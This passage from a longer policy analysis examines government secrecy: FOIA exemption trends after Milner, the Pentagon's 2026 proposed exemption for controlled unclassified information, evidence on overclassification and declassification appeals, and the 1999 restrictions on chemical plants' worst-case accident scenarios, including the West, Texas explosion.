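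In fiscal 2012, citations of Exemption 7(E) rose by roughly 43,500, to about 100,000. Citations of Exemption 2 had fallen by a similar amount, 39,821, the year before, as one would expect if agencies had switched from one exemption to the other with a delay.

Growth at the Department of Homeland Security could also explain the jump. The department's border and policing records fit Exemption 7(E) well. It ended fiscal 2011 with 42,417 overdue requests, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. Processing them would have raised the count even if Milner had lost.

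Homeland Security's growing share of requests could also explain the longer trend. The department processed 23% of all requests in 2011 and 61% in 2025. Suppose that Exemption 7(E) made up 35% of its citations and 6% of everyone else's in both years, and that its share of citations matched its share of requests. The government-wide figure would then have risen from about 13% to about 24%, almost exactly as it did, without any agency changing its behaviour. The 35% and 6% are invented, so this shows only that the department's growth could be enough. The Justice Department's summaries do not break down exemptions by department, but the agency files on FOIA.gov could be used to test whether, outside Homeland Security, the heaviest users of Exemption 2 turned to Exemption 7(E) after 2011.

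### Why fewer requests now end in full release

Homeland Security's growth explains less of the fall in full releases. New requests to one department can lower the percentage of requests that agencies release in full, but they can't by themselves reduce the number of full releases. That number fell from 236,474 in 2011 to about 156,000 in 2025, even though agencies processed more than twice as many requests.

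In 2011, the Department of Defense was among the departments that fully granted more than 60% of the requests they reviewed. Last year it fully granted fewer than 17%, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Pentagon seeks extraordinary new power to evade transparency*. The two figures may not be directly comparable, because the second appears to include requests that were never reviewed, such as those for which the department found no records. About half of all requests across the government were reviewed in 2025. If the same was true at the Department of Defense, its comparable rate would be about a third. That would still be a large fall, and it would not be due to Homeland Security's requests, which are counted separately.

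Danger claims may not be the main cause. Removing a single name turns a full release into a partial one, and the two main privacy exemptions rose from 51% of citations in 2011 to 61% in 2025. The mix of requests may have changed too. If an agency puts popular, harmless records online, people stop requesting them, and its rate of full release falls even though it has become more open.

Exemption 7(F), which Alito recommended, did not replace High 2 on any large scale. Exemption 7(F)'s share of citations has fallen by more than two thirds. The use of Exemption 3 did grow. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that agencies relied on 256 withholding statutes and that their use of such statutes doubled between 2012 and 2019. *Milner* does not seem to explain this growth, because the statute agencies used most protects visa records, which have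 little to do with High 2. Exemption 3 also makes up a slightly smaller share of citations now than it did in 2011.

Some agencies probably moved records from Exemption 2 to Exemption 7(E), since the Justice Department advised them to consider it and the 2012 jump is consistent with such a move. The totals don't show how many records moved. The best-documented example is the blast maps, which the government tried to withhold on three successive grounds. Even if many other records moved too, the ruling made a legal difference, because an agency using Exemption 7(E) must show that it compiled the record for law enforcement purposes, and a requester can contest that in court.

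### The Pentagon's 2026 request

After a ruling like *Milner*, an agency can still ask Congress for a broader exception, and Kagan had invited the government to do so. In 2017 the Pentagon asked for an exemption for unclassified military tactics and rules of engagement (Nicholas, *FAS*, 2017), and at the end of June 2026 it asked for much more.

The new request concerns controlled unclassified information (CUI), government information that is not classified but is subject to handling limits. Its dozens of categories include water assessments and agencies' responses to congressional oversight inquiries, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. A CUI label does not by itself exempt a record from FOIA.

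The Pentagon's draft, *Treatment under Freedom of Information Act of certain national security information* (2026), would add a section to the U.S. Code directly after the one that protects the blast maps. The secretary of defense could withhold CUI that would reveal "vulnerabilities" in the department's operations or programmes if exploiting them would probably cause significant disruption or damage. The secretary would have to find in writing that the public interest did not outweigh the harm to the department, and the public could ask to see the decision. State and local governments could not release this information, even if their own laws required it.

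The draft borrows most of its safeguards from the 2011 statute, but it would cover anything the department runs, not just critical infrastructure. A weakness that an enemy could exploit is often also a failure that taxpayers would want to know about. For example, a report that a missile keeps failing its tests, or that a shipyard can't repair submarines on time, reveals a vulnerability. The written decision and the balancing test would remain, but the public would depend on them far more for such reports than it does for maps of ammunition depots.

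The Pentagon argues that current law protects some categories of CUI but not others, so a single rule would be simpler and produce more consistent decisions. Refusing the request could also lead officials to classify sensitive records that they have no other way to protect.

The Reporters Committee replies that the secretary could satisfy every part of the test just by saying so, which slightly overstates the problem. The draft covers only information that officials have "properly designated" as CUI under the existing presidential order, and its definition of vulnerability gives a judge a standard to apply. The committee makes a stronger point when it compares the draft with the rules for classified records. Officials may not classify a record to hide lawbreaking or prevent embarrassment, and classification is supposed to end eventually. The draft contains neither limit, so unclassified records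 could stay secret with fewer restrictions than classified ones.

EPIC (2026), a privacy organisation, reports that it joined a coalition of transparency and press freedom groups that wrote to four congressional committees to oppose the proposal. Congress could enact the proposal in the annual defence bill, as it did with the 2011 statute. The U.S. Senate armed services committee's version of that bill, *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), does not include the proposal, and neither do the general provisions of the House committee's version on Bill Sponsor, a legislation website. But both committees wrote their bills before the Pentagon made its request.

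The House passed its bill by 216 to 212 on 22 July, as Lee reported in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (2026). Senate Democrats had blocked their chamber's version the week before over their objections to the war in Iran. By mid-September, according to POGO, a government watchdog group, the two chambers were about to start negotiating a final text. Negotiators could still add the Pentagon's section.

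## How much classified material should not be classified

Classification has limits that the Pentagon's proposed exemption lacks, but only someone who can read the records can tell whether officials respect those limits. Auditors have read samples, and others have offered estimates. Their figures for the share of classified material that should not be secret range from about 3% to 90%, mainly because they asked different questions or guessed.

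### How one decision spreads

Information becomes classified in two ways. In original classification, an authorised official decides for the first time that disclosing something would damage national security, and marks it Confidential, Secret or Top Secret depending on how serious the damage would be. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the part of the National Archives that supervises classification, reported that only 1,661 people had this authority in fiscal 2024 (*Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States*, 2025). In derivative classification, someone quotes or summarises classified information in a new document and copies the marking. Most people with a security clearance can do that.

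Suppose a senior Navy official decides that the range of a new sonar is Secret. The official records this original decision in a classification guide that staff use to decide what to mark and at what level. An engineer writes a test report that mentions the range and marks it Secret. An analyst puts the figure in a briefing. A budget officer pastes the briefing into an email, and five colleagues send replies that quote it. The original decision has produced eight derivative ones. If the manufacturer had already printed the range in a sales brochure, all nine decisions are wrong, even though the eight people who repeated the official's decision followed the rules.

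Classification errors can also multiply when people copy from classified documents. Officials are supposed to mark each paragraph separately, so that readers can tell which parts are secret. If the engineer marks only the report as a whole, an analyst who copies nothing but the test dates may mark those Secret too. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) found this risk at the State Department, where none of the 100 letters, memos and similar papers it examined for *Classified Information* (1993) had paragraph markings.

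For fiscal 2017, agencies reported 58,501 original classification decisions and an estimated 49 million derivative ones, according to ISOO's *2017 Report to the President*. That is about 845 derivative decisions for every original one, although many of the derivative decisions copied markings from earlier years. A single decision may cover a long report or a one-line email. One agency that ISOO inspected in 2024 had reported creating hundreds of classified documents, but most were email replies and forwards.

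### Why the counts stopped

The 2017 totals are the last published for the whole government. In 2004, agencies reported 351,150 original and 15.3 million derivative decisions, according to ISOO's *Report to the President 2004*. By 2017, original decisions had fallen by 83% and derivative ones had more than tripled.

The Federation of American Scientists (2017), a research group that tracked government secrecy, thought the fall in new secrets was probably real. It assumed that errors in the data had stayed roughly constant, but they had not always done so. Reported original decisions dropped from 2.5 million in 1988 to about 500,000 in 1989, which ISOO attributed to the Navy correcting serious faults in its sampling. The Federation of American Scientists (2016) had also reported that the State Department's inspector general found faults in that department's counts. In addition, officials can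 replace many original decisions with one broad entry in a classification guide, after which every new document classified under it counts as derivative. A fall in original decisions could therefore leave just as much information secret.

ISOO dropped the counts from its next report, which had 12 pages instead of 69. Its director, Mark Bradley, cited the difficulty of collecting and analysing agencies' figures, according to Unredacted's *ISOO’s FY2018 Classification Report to the President* (2019). ISOO said better methods would take several years. It planned to introduce a new questionnaire in 2020, but *Fiscal Year (FY) 2020 Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) Annual Reporting Requirements* (Bradley, 2020) postponed it because of the pandemic and excused agencies from filling in the old counting form.

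ISOO has still not resumed the counts. It had good reason to distrust the old ones, because inspectors general, federal agencies' internal watchdogs, found problems with the figures at ten of 13 agencies in 2013 and at seven in 2016. But without a replacement, nobody outside the government can tell whether officials have classified more or less since 2017.

### What the audits measured

Two speakers gave the highest estimates of overclassification at a 2016 hearing of the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, published as *Examining the Costs of Overclassification on Transparency and Security* (2017), but neither explained where the numbers came from. The chairman cited estimates that 50% to 90% of classified material is "not properly labeled". Tom Blanton, director of the National Security Archive, a research group that collects declassified documents, then said that security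 officials are wrong 50% to 90% of the time when they call something classified. These claims differ because a document can have a faulty label and still deserve to be secret.

Blanton gave examples of reviewers contradicting each other. In one, the Pentagon's Joint Staff had just sent the archive a 1986 document with the text blacked out, saying its release would seriously damage national security. The archive had received the same document in full in 2010. Blanton chose these examples to make his point, so they can't show how often reviewers disagree.

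Auditors have produced better figures, which the table groups by what they measure. The Federation of American Scientists' *Archive Audit Suggests Overclassification is Rampant* describes one of the audits in the table, a 2006 review of records that agencies had pulled from the open shelves of the National Archives.

| Question | Material examined | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Are the markings correct? | 1,006 documents at ten agencies (ISOO, 2017) | 64% had at least one error |
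| Is the document overclassified? | The same 1,006 documents | 4% were |
| Did a new document need to be secret? | 345 documents from early 1992 (GAO) | 4% did not, and another 12.5% were questionable |
| Was it right to withdraw an older record from public view? | A sample of withdrawn records (2006 audit) | 64% clearly yes, 24% clearly no, 12% questionable |
| Can agencies now release a record that someone has requested? | Pages reviewed on request, 1984–1992 (GAO) | More than 90% released in full or in part |
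| Can the government release a record after about 30 years? | 10.7 million pages reviewed in 1992 (GAO) | 88% released |

The first two rows show how much the result depends on the question. ISOO's inspectors found errors in 64% of the documents they read, but the common errors were leaving out the source list or the classifier's name. Only 40 documents were overclassified. ISOO had mostly chosen agencies that it knew or suspected were careless about marking, so the 64% probably overstates the error rate elsewhere.

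GAO came closer to testing whether officials keep the wrong things secret. Its staff read 345 recent documents from offices at the State and Defense Departments and asked the people who wrote them why they were classified. The writers conceded that 15 of them (4%) should not have been. GAO doubted that another 43 needed classification, and most of the unnecessary or doubtful cases concerned travel or personal security. The 4% is probably too low, since it includes only documents that the offices themselves conceded. GAO also warned that its sample might not represent the government as a whole. ISOO's larger reviews from the same period found unnecessary classification in almost 7% of documents in 1991 and 3% in 1992.

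GAO's interviews also suggest why mistakes happened. Of 84 State Department staff, 41 could not recognise any of the criteria for classifying information, and most wrongly believed that they had original classification authority. The presidential order then in force required officials who were in doubt to treat information as classified until someone with authority made a decision, which was due within 30 days. ISOO saw little sign that anyone asked for that decision.

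The 2006 audit found a worse result, although the people it assessed were trained and had the latest guides. William Leonard, then ISOO's director, said they "got it clearly right only 64% of the time". The audit covered historical records that the public had already been able to read, and the case for hiding them was probably weaker than for a new war plan. The Federation of American Scientists therefore went too far in calling the audit, in effect, a snapshot of classification across the government.

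The last two rows do not measure classification mistakes. A record may deserve protection when an official writes it and be harmless 30 years later. "Released in part" can also mean that most of the text stayed secret. GAO's finding that officials wrongly classified few documents is therefore compatible with its finding that agencies could release nearly everything people asked for.

### A law against something it did not define

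In 2010 Congress passed the Reducing Over-Classification Act, which ordered inspectors general to evaluate how their agencies classified information. The Act didn't define overclassification, so the inspectors asked the Information Security Oversight Office, which told them to count information as overclassified if it failed to meet the standards for classification in the presidential order. Under this definition, a newspaper article or an embassy dinner menu marked Secret would be overclassified.

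The Federation of American Scientists argued that this definition left out the most important cases. The order permits officials to classify an enormous range of information but never requires them to. That range included the CIA's use of waterboarding in interrogations and the bulk collection of Americans' phone records. The group proposed a broader definition that would also cover secrets that meet the order's standard but block useful sharing of information or prevent the public from consenting to major policies. The broader definition captures what troubles many critics, but it is hard to audit because two honest inspectors could disagree about whether the public needed to know.

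The inspectors used the narrow version. The Justice Department's inspector found many marking errors but no sign of widespread misclassification. The Defense Department's inspector found discrepancies in 70% of the documents and all of the emails it reviewed. The Federation of American Scientists complained in *DoD Inspector General Report on Overclassification Misses the Mark* that this inspector had studied how officials classify information but ignored what they classify.

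The *Summary Report of Inspectors General Efforts* (2019), from the council of federal inspectors general (CIGIE), reports that five of the 13 inspectors found instances of overclassification in 2013 and three did in 2016. The drop could mean that practice improved, but the counts don't show how many documents were involved, since an agency with one unnecessary secret counts the same as an agency with thousands.

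By the written standard, between 3% and 17% of new documents in these samples should not have been classified. Most of the samples are more than 30 years old. Nobody has measured how much information meets the standard but would be better released, and that share could be much larger.

### When secrets expire

GAO concluded that the government held so many secrets mainly because officials kept them too long, and less because they had classified the wrong things. A 1978 presidential order required classification to end automatically after six years, with exceptions. Officials applied that limit less than 10% of the time and extended secrecy to 20 years in about two thirds of cases.

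A 1982 order dropped the limit. Officials who could not name an end date could mark a document for their agency to decide later. This soon became a habit, and only 11 of the 345 documents GAO read had an end date or event. Staff said many office computers inserted the open-ended marking by default. About nine in ten of the documents that repeated material from earlier classified sources had inherited the open-ended marking.

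Classification now ends automatically when a record is 25 years old, unless an approved exemption applies. Agencies review records before the deadline to find the exempt ones. They reviewed 83 million pages in fiscal 2017 and released 55%. Much of this review is pass-fail, so a single sensitive passage can keep a whole document closed until another review at 50 years. The Information Security Oversight Office found that reviewers generally applied their instructions correctly, but it faulted the instructions as too cautious.

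People can also ask an agency to review a specific record through mandatory declassification review. As under FOIA, reviewers redact the sensitive parts and release the rest. In fiscal 2017, agencies released at least part of what people sought in 91% of these requests but released only 51% in full, slightly less than the rate under pass-fail review. The comparison is rough because the two sets of records differ, but it suggests that agencies could open many more old documents by redacting them.

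Records from 2001 reach the 25-year deadline this year. The Public Interest Declassification Board, an advisory body that Congress created in 2000, used its *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) to ask for priority release of two sets of records from the commission that investigated the September 11 attacks. One is a 7,000-word summary of what intelligence agencies had told the president about al-Qaeda, and the other contains 17 interview transcripts. The commission had wanted them released. The board sees the delay as a symptom of wider failures and wants agencies to modernise their systems, but it does not estimate how much material is overclassified.

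Some newly classified material may now stay secret for less time. Officials set a limit of ten years or less in 66% of original classification decisions in 2017, up from 30% the year before. ISOO thought the likely reason was the cost of protecting secrets.

### The appeals panel

Someone who loses a mandatory declassification review can appeal within the agency and then to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, which a presidential order created in 1995. Its members come from the State, Defense and Justice Departments, the National Archives, the office that coordinates the intelligence agencies, and the National Security Advisor's staff. The CIA can add a voting member when the panel reviews CIA information. Only the president can overrule the panel's decisions to declassify.

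The panel disagrees with agencies far more often than judges do. In fiscal 2017 it ruled on 338 documents, releasing 197 in full and 119 in part. It upheld complete secrecy for the other 22, or 7%. In fiscal 2024 it did so for seven of 33. Unlike judges, the panel's members come from the departments that create and use these secrets, so its record is some of the best evidence that agencies often withhold more than security requires.

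That figure is still not an error rate for classified documents in general, because requesters choose records that interest them and appeal only the refusals they think worth fighting. Appeals also take so long that a secret may no longer need protecting by the time they are decided. In 2024 the panel released documents from 1961 about American involvement in Laos, in a case that, judging by its number, began in 2014, and the agency may have been right to refuse at first.

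Many appeals do not involve a refusal. In 2017, 76% of new appeals reached the panel because an agency had missed its one-year deadline. If the panel releases those records, it is not reversing a refusal, because the agency had not yet made a decision.

Challenges from inside the government show how unstable such rates can be. Officials who hold classified documents can formally dispute the markings. In 2015 they won at least partly in 411 of 814 challenges, according to Scott Amey of the watchdog group POGO, who testified at the 2016 hearing. In 2017 they won 58 of 721. The drop probably reflects a change in the kinds of documents people challenged more than an improvement in the accuracy of classification. Only three of the 2017 challenges came from the six main intelligence agencies.

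The panel's greatest weakness is that it is slow. It decided 50 appeals in 2017, 37 in 2018 and 14 in 2024, and more than 1,200 are waiting. At the 2024 rate, it would need about 86 years to clear them, even if no new ones arrived.

On 17 August 2026 ISOO (2026) issued new procedures that let the panel vote to send a case back to an agency that never answered. The agency gets another year to make a first decision, or 180 days to decide an internal appeal, plus 30 days for the panel to notify it. The case stays on the panel's list in the meantime. ISOO's director, Michael Thomas, wrote in ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026) that missed deadlines account for more than half of the backlog. The panel will also look for appeals that raise the same issue, so that one ruling can settle several.

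Sending cases back could free the panel to work on real disputes. But it also gives more time to agencies that have already missed a deadline. The notice sets no penalty for missing the new one, so a requester who has waited years may wait longer and gain nothing.

The rules on precedent may matter more. Agencies must now revise their classification guides to reflect the panel's rulings and confirm to panel staff that they have done so. In the sonar example, a ruling that opened one old test report would require the Navy to correct the entry in its guide, so staff would stop copying the mistake. The effect of these rules will depend heavily on enforcement. Eight of the nine guides that ISOO examined in 2024 failed to meet at least one requirement.

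### Is caution cheaper than a leak?

Officials who favour secrecy in doubtful cases have a reasonable argument. An informant may die if officials wrongly release their name, while a historian may have to wait for a travel plan that was wrongly classified. Short deadlines carry a similar risk. ISOO and agency reviewers supported dropping the six-year limit in 1982 partly because they believed it led to the release of information that clearly needed longer protection.

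This argument often succeeds for a single document, but it is weaker as a basis for policy on millions of documents, because it assumes that someone will later declassify the ones that didn't need to be secret. At the end of fiscal 2017, 20,556 requests for declassification review had been waiting for more than a year. If nobody gets round to reviewing a document that was classified unnecessarily, its secrecy is in effect permanent.

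Too much secrecy can also damage security. The 9/11 Commission found that overclassification interfered with intelligence sharing, and members of the Public Interest Declassification Board made the same complaint in November 2025. The Federation of American Scientists noted that Chelsea Manning and Edward Snowden, who leaked huge numbers of classified files, both said the government had wrongly withheld the information from the public. The federation wanted the Defense Department's inspector general to examine whether they were even partly right, and whether other employees felt the same way.

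The financial cost of overclassification is harder to judge. The government spent an estimated $18.39 billion on classification in 2017, but much of this went on background checks, secure buildings and computer systems. The government would need most of those even if officials classified only what they should.

### Proposals for reform

Most proposals for reform draw on the Moynihan Commission, a bipartisan body that Congress created in the 1990s, chaired by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan. In its unanimous 1997 report, the commission called secrecy "a mode of regulation" that citizens do not even know applies to them. Its main recommendation was a statute to govern classification, which has rested almost entirely on presidential orders. It also wanted officials to consider the likelihood of the threat, the cost of protecting the information and the public benefit of release, as well as the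 possible damage from disclosure. By 2016 the government had carried out three of the commission's 16 recommendations and part of seven others, but Congress has still not passed the statute.

Leonard, the former ISOO director, told the 2016 hearing that the executive branch was neither able nor willing to reform itself. He recommended sanctions for officials who classify improperly and independent experts to review disputed secrets for Congress and the courts. The presidential order already allows sanctions, and the 2010 Act lets agencies reward staff for classifying accurately, but the 13 inspectors general recorded no use of either.

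The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, published the latest proposals on 18 September 2026 in *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*. The institute repeats the call for a statute and wants a task force to define "damage to the national security" strictly. A statute could give courts and Congress a firmer standard, but it would not necessarily reduce secrecy. Congress already regulates nuclear secrets through the Atomic Energy Act, and the Federation of American Scientists complained that these separate rules disrupt the handling of other classified records.

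The institute also proposes financial penalties for the leaders of agencies that habitually overclassify, and awards for staff who successfully challenge a marking. These would address incentives that now favour secrecy. Penalising habitual overclassification requires measuring it, so the institute asks for standard counts and annual public audits. Those audits would have to judge whether documents needed to be secret, since marking errors and appeal results don't show what share of documents is overclassified.

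Another proposal would make each agency spend 10% as much on declassification as it spends on classification, or about $1.8 billion a year in total based on the 2017 estimate. But agencies report their own classification costs, so the rule would give them a reason to understate those costs. Their figures are already erratic. Reported spending on security clearance investigations fell from $1.5 billion in 2021 to about $300 million in 2023, then rose to $983 million in 2024, and ISOO could not tell whether the earlier drops were real or a matter of accounting.

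The institute also proposes doubling the National Archives' budget and letting it declassify other agencies' records once they are 25 years old. At present the archives must send such a record back to the agency that created it, which may pass parts of it to several others for review, and any of them can delay the release. Ending those referrals would remove one of the main causes of delay, but an archivist may not know that a name in a record belongs to a living CIA source. Congress could deal with that risk by giving the agency a fixed period to object before the archives could release the record.

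## Chemical plants and the publication of worst-case accident plans

A chemical plant's accident scenarios come from a private company, whereas the blast maps and classified files belonged to the government. The company must write down how badly its own operations could hurt the neighbours and let them read it. These scenarios are the closest older precedent for AI developers' safety reports. Congress created a narrow danger exception for them in 1999.

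### What a worst-case scenario contains

After a gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, and several large accidents followed in the United States, Congress amended the Clean Air Act in 1990. The amendments require plants that hold more than a set quantity of certain toxic or flammable chemicals to write a risk management plan, which must be open to the public. The first plans were due in June 1999, and about 15,000 facilities filed them, including refineries, water treatment plants and cold-storage warehouses.

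The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) relied partly on publicity to make chemical plants safer. The EPA's *Assessment of the Incentives Created by Public Disclosure* (2000) explains that the agency chose this approach over requiring specific new safety measures. The idea was that neighbours would read the accident plans, compare the plants and press the worst ones to improve.

Each plan includes a five-year accident history, a description of the plant's safety measures and an analysis of what an accident could do outside the plant. EPA and Department of Justice's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2000), a proposed rule, sets out the method. The plant assumes that its largest vessel or pipe releases all its contents. For a toxic gas, it normally also assumes a wind of 1.5 metres per second and very stable air, which keeps the cloud together. It then models how far the gas would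 travel before it stopped threatening serious harm. The plant draws a circle of that radius and reports how many people live inside it and whether it contains schools or parks. It also describes a more likely accident, for which it chooses most of the assumptions itself.

The population figure is higher than the number of people one accident would expose, because a cloud drifts downwind in a narrow plume and misses most of the circle. If the plume covered a tenth of the circle and residents were spread evenly, an accident at a plant reporting 50,000 residents would expose about 5,000. The scenario also doesn't include the probability of an accident. It works better for comparing plants than for predicting what will happen at a particular one.

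### From the web to the reading room

EPA had meant to put the complete plans online, as nearly all of its advisory subcommittee had recommended. The FBI objected that anyone in the world could then search for targets without leaving a trace, and chemical manufacturers raised similar fears. EPA agreed to post the plans without the scenarios. But FOIA covers electronic records, so a requester could still have obtained the whole database and posted it.

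Congress closed that route on 5 August 1999 with the *Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act* (1999). The last part of the title refers to a separate provision that largely released sellers of propane and other fuels from the planning rules. They had argued that their products never belonged on a list with toxic chemicals. The propane industry was "elated", according to EHS Today's *RMP Law Reduces Most Propane Rules* (1999).

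The Act exempts the worst-case accident scenarios from FOIA and forbids officials to hand out the scenario pages, EPA's database of them, or any state or national ranking of plants based on them. Fines can reach $1 million a year. But officials may tell residents the same facts in another format, and a company may publish its own scenario. The exemption would have lapsed after a year unless the government had assessed the terrorist risk and the safety benefits of disclosure, and then issued a rule. The rule took effect on 4 August 2000, one day before the deadline.

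That rule, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Distribution of Off-Site Consequence Analysis Information* (2000), requires the government to keep paper copies of the scenarios in at least 50 reading rooms. Visitors who show photo identification and sign in can read the scenarios of up to ten plants a month from anywhere in the country. They can also read the scenarios of every plant in the area where they live or work, and of any plant whose danger zone reaches into it. They can take notes but can't make photocopies. People can also enter an address on a website to learn whether it might lie in a danger zone.

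This is a thoughtful compromise for someone worried about one plant, but it works badly for comparing plants, which was how EPA expected publicity to improve safety. At ten plants a month, reading all 15,000 scenarios would take 125 years. The Act also provided that EPA "shall establish" a national database that people could read but not copy, but the rule changed this to "is authorized to establish".

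### The evidence about terrorists

The Department of Justice's *Assessment of the Increased Risk of Terrorist or Other Criminal Activity* (2000) concluded that the risk of a terrorist attack on a chemical plant was "real and credible". It argued that an online database would offer "one-stop shopping" for targets. Terrorists wanted weapons that could kill large numbers of people, and blowing open a tank might look easier than making a chemical weapon. Attackers had caused releases from industrial plants abroad, and police in the United States had stopped two plots in two years.

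The plots are weaker evidence about the effect of publication than about terrorists' intentions. Critics pointed out that the American criminals already knew the plants they had targeted. The final rule, Department of Justice and EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2000), answers that the plots still showed an interest in this kind of attack. That is true, but the question under the Act was how much the internet would add to the danger. The department had no measurements of this, but it argued sensibly that the most useful facts for an attacker, such as the number of people within reach of a cloud, were not yet in a searchable national collection, and that criminals usually avoid asking for information in person.

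One critic asked why the same reasoning would not also justify banning baseball schedules and stadium seating capacities from the internet. The two agencies replied that a plant, unlike a stadium, can be used as the weapon, and that the scenarios also show the area and buildings a release could affect. This distinction limits the exception in a way that the mosaic theory does not.

The agencies' case was weaker when they weighed attacks against accidents. Plants had reported 1,913 accidents over about five years, with 33 deaths, all on site, and more than $1 billion in property damage. No attack on an American plant had succeeded. The agencies admitted they could not estimate how many deaths each option would prevent or cause. They restricted the scenarios because an attack could be far worse than an accident, and because publication would help attackers immediately but make plants safer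 only over time.

### Did disclosure make plants safer?

The public had hardly seen the scenarios, so nobody could yet study their effect. EPA looked instead at the Toxics Release Inventory, an annual public record of pollution from individual facilities. Reported emissions fell 43% between 1988 and 1997 while industrial production grew. Seven companies that the press had repeatedly named among the worst polluters cut theirs by 65% to 95%.

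This comparison is biased in favour of disclosure, because companies with unusually high emissions in one year will often report lower ones later whatever the newspapers write, and they also have more pollution to cut. EPA made a better comparison between nine heavily criticised facilities and similar ones in the same regions and industries without bad press. Only the criticised facilities cut their emissions. But nine facilities is a small sample, and EPA called the exercise informal. Industry commenters credited the national decline mainly to economics, technology and other regulations.

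The inventory also records routine pollution, which a plant can cut without becoming less likely to explode. The Blue Plains sewage works in Washington, D.C., provides more direct evidence about accidents. In late 1999 the Washington Post ran articles about the plant, using scenario details that the plant had chosen to include in its public summary. The water authority improved security and moved up its plan to replace its chlorine by a year and a half. After the September 2001 attacks, it got rid of the chlorine within weeks for fear of terrorism.

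In Delaware and Nevada, which already had their own accident prevention laws, some plants switched chemicals or kept smaller stocks to avoid filing a federal plan. EPA argued that these plants probably wanted to avoid publicity, because the state and federal rules otherwise required much the same work. This is the best evidence that the prospect of disclosure changed what plants kept on site, though EPA inferred the motive. A plant that holds less chlorine may also need more deliveries, which moves some of the danger onto the roads.

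The evidence suggests that publicity sometimes works, particularly when people can search and compare. There is much less evidence on how well paper copies in a reading room would work. Unlike the name of a spy, a chemical hazard can be removed. Once a plant has replaced its chlorine, as Blue Plains did, the old scenario is of no use to a terrorist, so public pressure can reduce the danger that justified secrecy.

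### Secrecy arrived before security

The 1999 Act also ordered the Attorney General to review the plants' security and report to Congress within three years. The report was late, and the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued over the delay, according to EHS Today's *What If Terrorists Target U.S. Chemical Plants?*. In March 2003 GAO found that the federal government had still not comprehensively assessed the industry's vulnerability, and that no agency tracked whether plants had improved their security. The Congressional Research Service (2005) noted that many plants were still not covered by federal security rules two years later. Congress authorised rules for high-risk plants in 2006 and let them lapse in 2023.

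Agencies acted faster to remove information. After September 2001, EPA took down the parts of the risk management plans that it had kept online. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut down its whole website and restored it in stages. The Department of Transportation ended open access to its pipeline maps, and the Government Printing Office told libraries to destroy a CD-ROM about public water supplies.

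These removals were understandable as emergency measures because officials did not know what attackers would try next. But only a year earlier, the government had weighed the risk of posting the plans and decided to keep just the most sensitive parts offline. EPA's removal went beyond that decision and, unlike the 1999 Act, had no deadline to force a review.

### The explosion in West, Texas

On 17 April 2013 a fire at the West Fertilizer Company in West, Texas, set off about 30 tons of ammonium nitrate. The explosion killed 15 people, 12 of them emergency responders, and injured more than 260. It also damaged schools, homes and a nursing home.

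The restrictions on worst-case scenarios did not hide this danger. The company had filed a risk management plan for ammonia, but ammonium nitrate was not on EPA's list, so nobody had to work out how far an explosion would reach. A resident who visited a reading room would have found only a scenario for an ammonia leak.

A resident could have learned that the ammonium nitrate was there. A separate 1986 federal law requires companies to report their stocks of hazardous chemicals to state and local bodies, which must show the reports to anyone who asks. West Fertilizer had told the state that it held up to 270 tons. But such a report gives the quantity of a chemical without explaining what might happen to the chemical. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents, found that the firefighters had not understood how the ammonium nitrate might behave in a fire.

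In May 2014 the office of Greg Abbott, the Texas attorney general, ruled that the state health department had to withhold these reports under a state homeland security law, which protects information likely to help someone build an explosive weapon. Abbott suggested that residents ask the companies directly, but they would have to guess which companies to ask. The ruling was also hard to reconcile with the federal duty to show the reports on request.

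The concern behind the ruling was real, because bombers have used ammonium nitrate and someone could use the reports to find a place to steal it. In 2016 the federal Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives concluded that the fire at West was deliberate, although the Chemical Safety Board did not settle on a cause. But an arsonist can find a fertilizer depot in a small town without reading its inventory. The state could also have told residents the name and approximate quantity of each chemical while withholding its location on the site.

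The table distinguishes between information that residents could not get and information that few of them used. The usage figures come from EPA's 2000 assessment and its *Information Collection Request Submitted to OMB for Review and Approval* (2022).

| Information | Could residents get it? | Estimated use |
|---|---|---|
| How far an ammonium nitrate explosion at West could reach | No, because nobody had to calculate it | None |
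| Official national ranking of plants by worst-case scenario | No, since 1999 | None |
| Reports of chemical stocks | Yes, on request, until the Texas health department began refusing in 2014 | About 3,500 requests a year nationally (2000) |
| Distance and population in a plant's scenario | Yes, on paper | 15 reading-room visitors a year (2022) |
| Whether an address may lie in a danger zone | Yes, online or by post | 262 people a year (2022) |

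The estimate of 15 visitors a year includes state reading rooms, but even if all 15 went to the 55 federal rooms, each room would get about one visitor every four years. EPA attributed the low use to the pandemic and, before that, to competition from RTK-Net, a website that publishes environmental data. But RTK-Net could not have obtained the restricted scenarios through FOIA, so its users were probably accepting less information for convenience.

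EPA's earlier figures suggest that inconvenience, rather than lack of interest, explains much of the low use. Around 2000, when paper reports of chemical stocks drew 3,500 requests a year, the online database RTK-Net was handling 240,000 searches. Scorecard, a site that ranked polluters and explained the health effects of their chemicals, served about 600,000 pages a month. These totals include journalists, companies and idle visitors, and looking at a page doesn't make a plant safer. Still, the public was probably curious about more than the data that happened to be online.

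People also pay more attention when they have seen the danger. The 1999 Act required most plants to hold a public meeting about their scenarios, though small businesses could post a summary instead. One California agency sent hundreds of invitations for each of its meetings, and two to five people typically came. About 500 people came to a meeting in Henderson, Nevada, which had had two major accidents in 11 years.

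Some of the low use was a side effect of the penalties. According to EPA, many local officials refused to collect or discuss the scenarios because they feared punishment for accidental disclosure. The Act punishes only deliberate disclosure and lets officials describe the contents. Residents therefore lost access to information that Congress meant them to have.

### The rules since West

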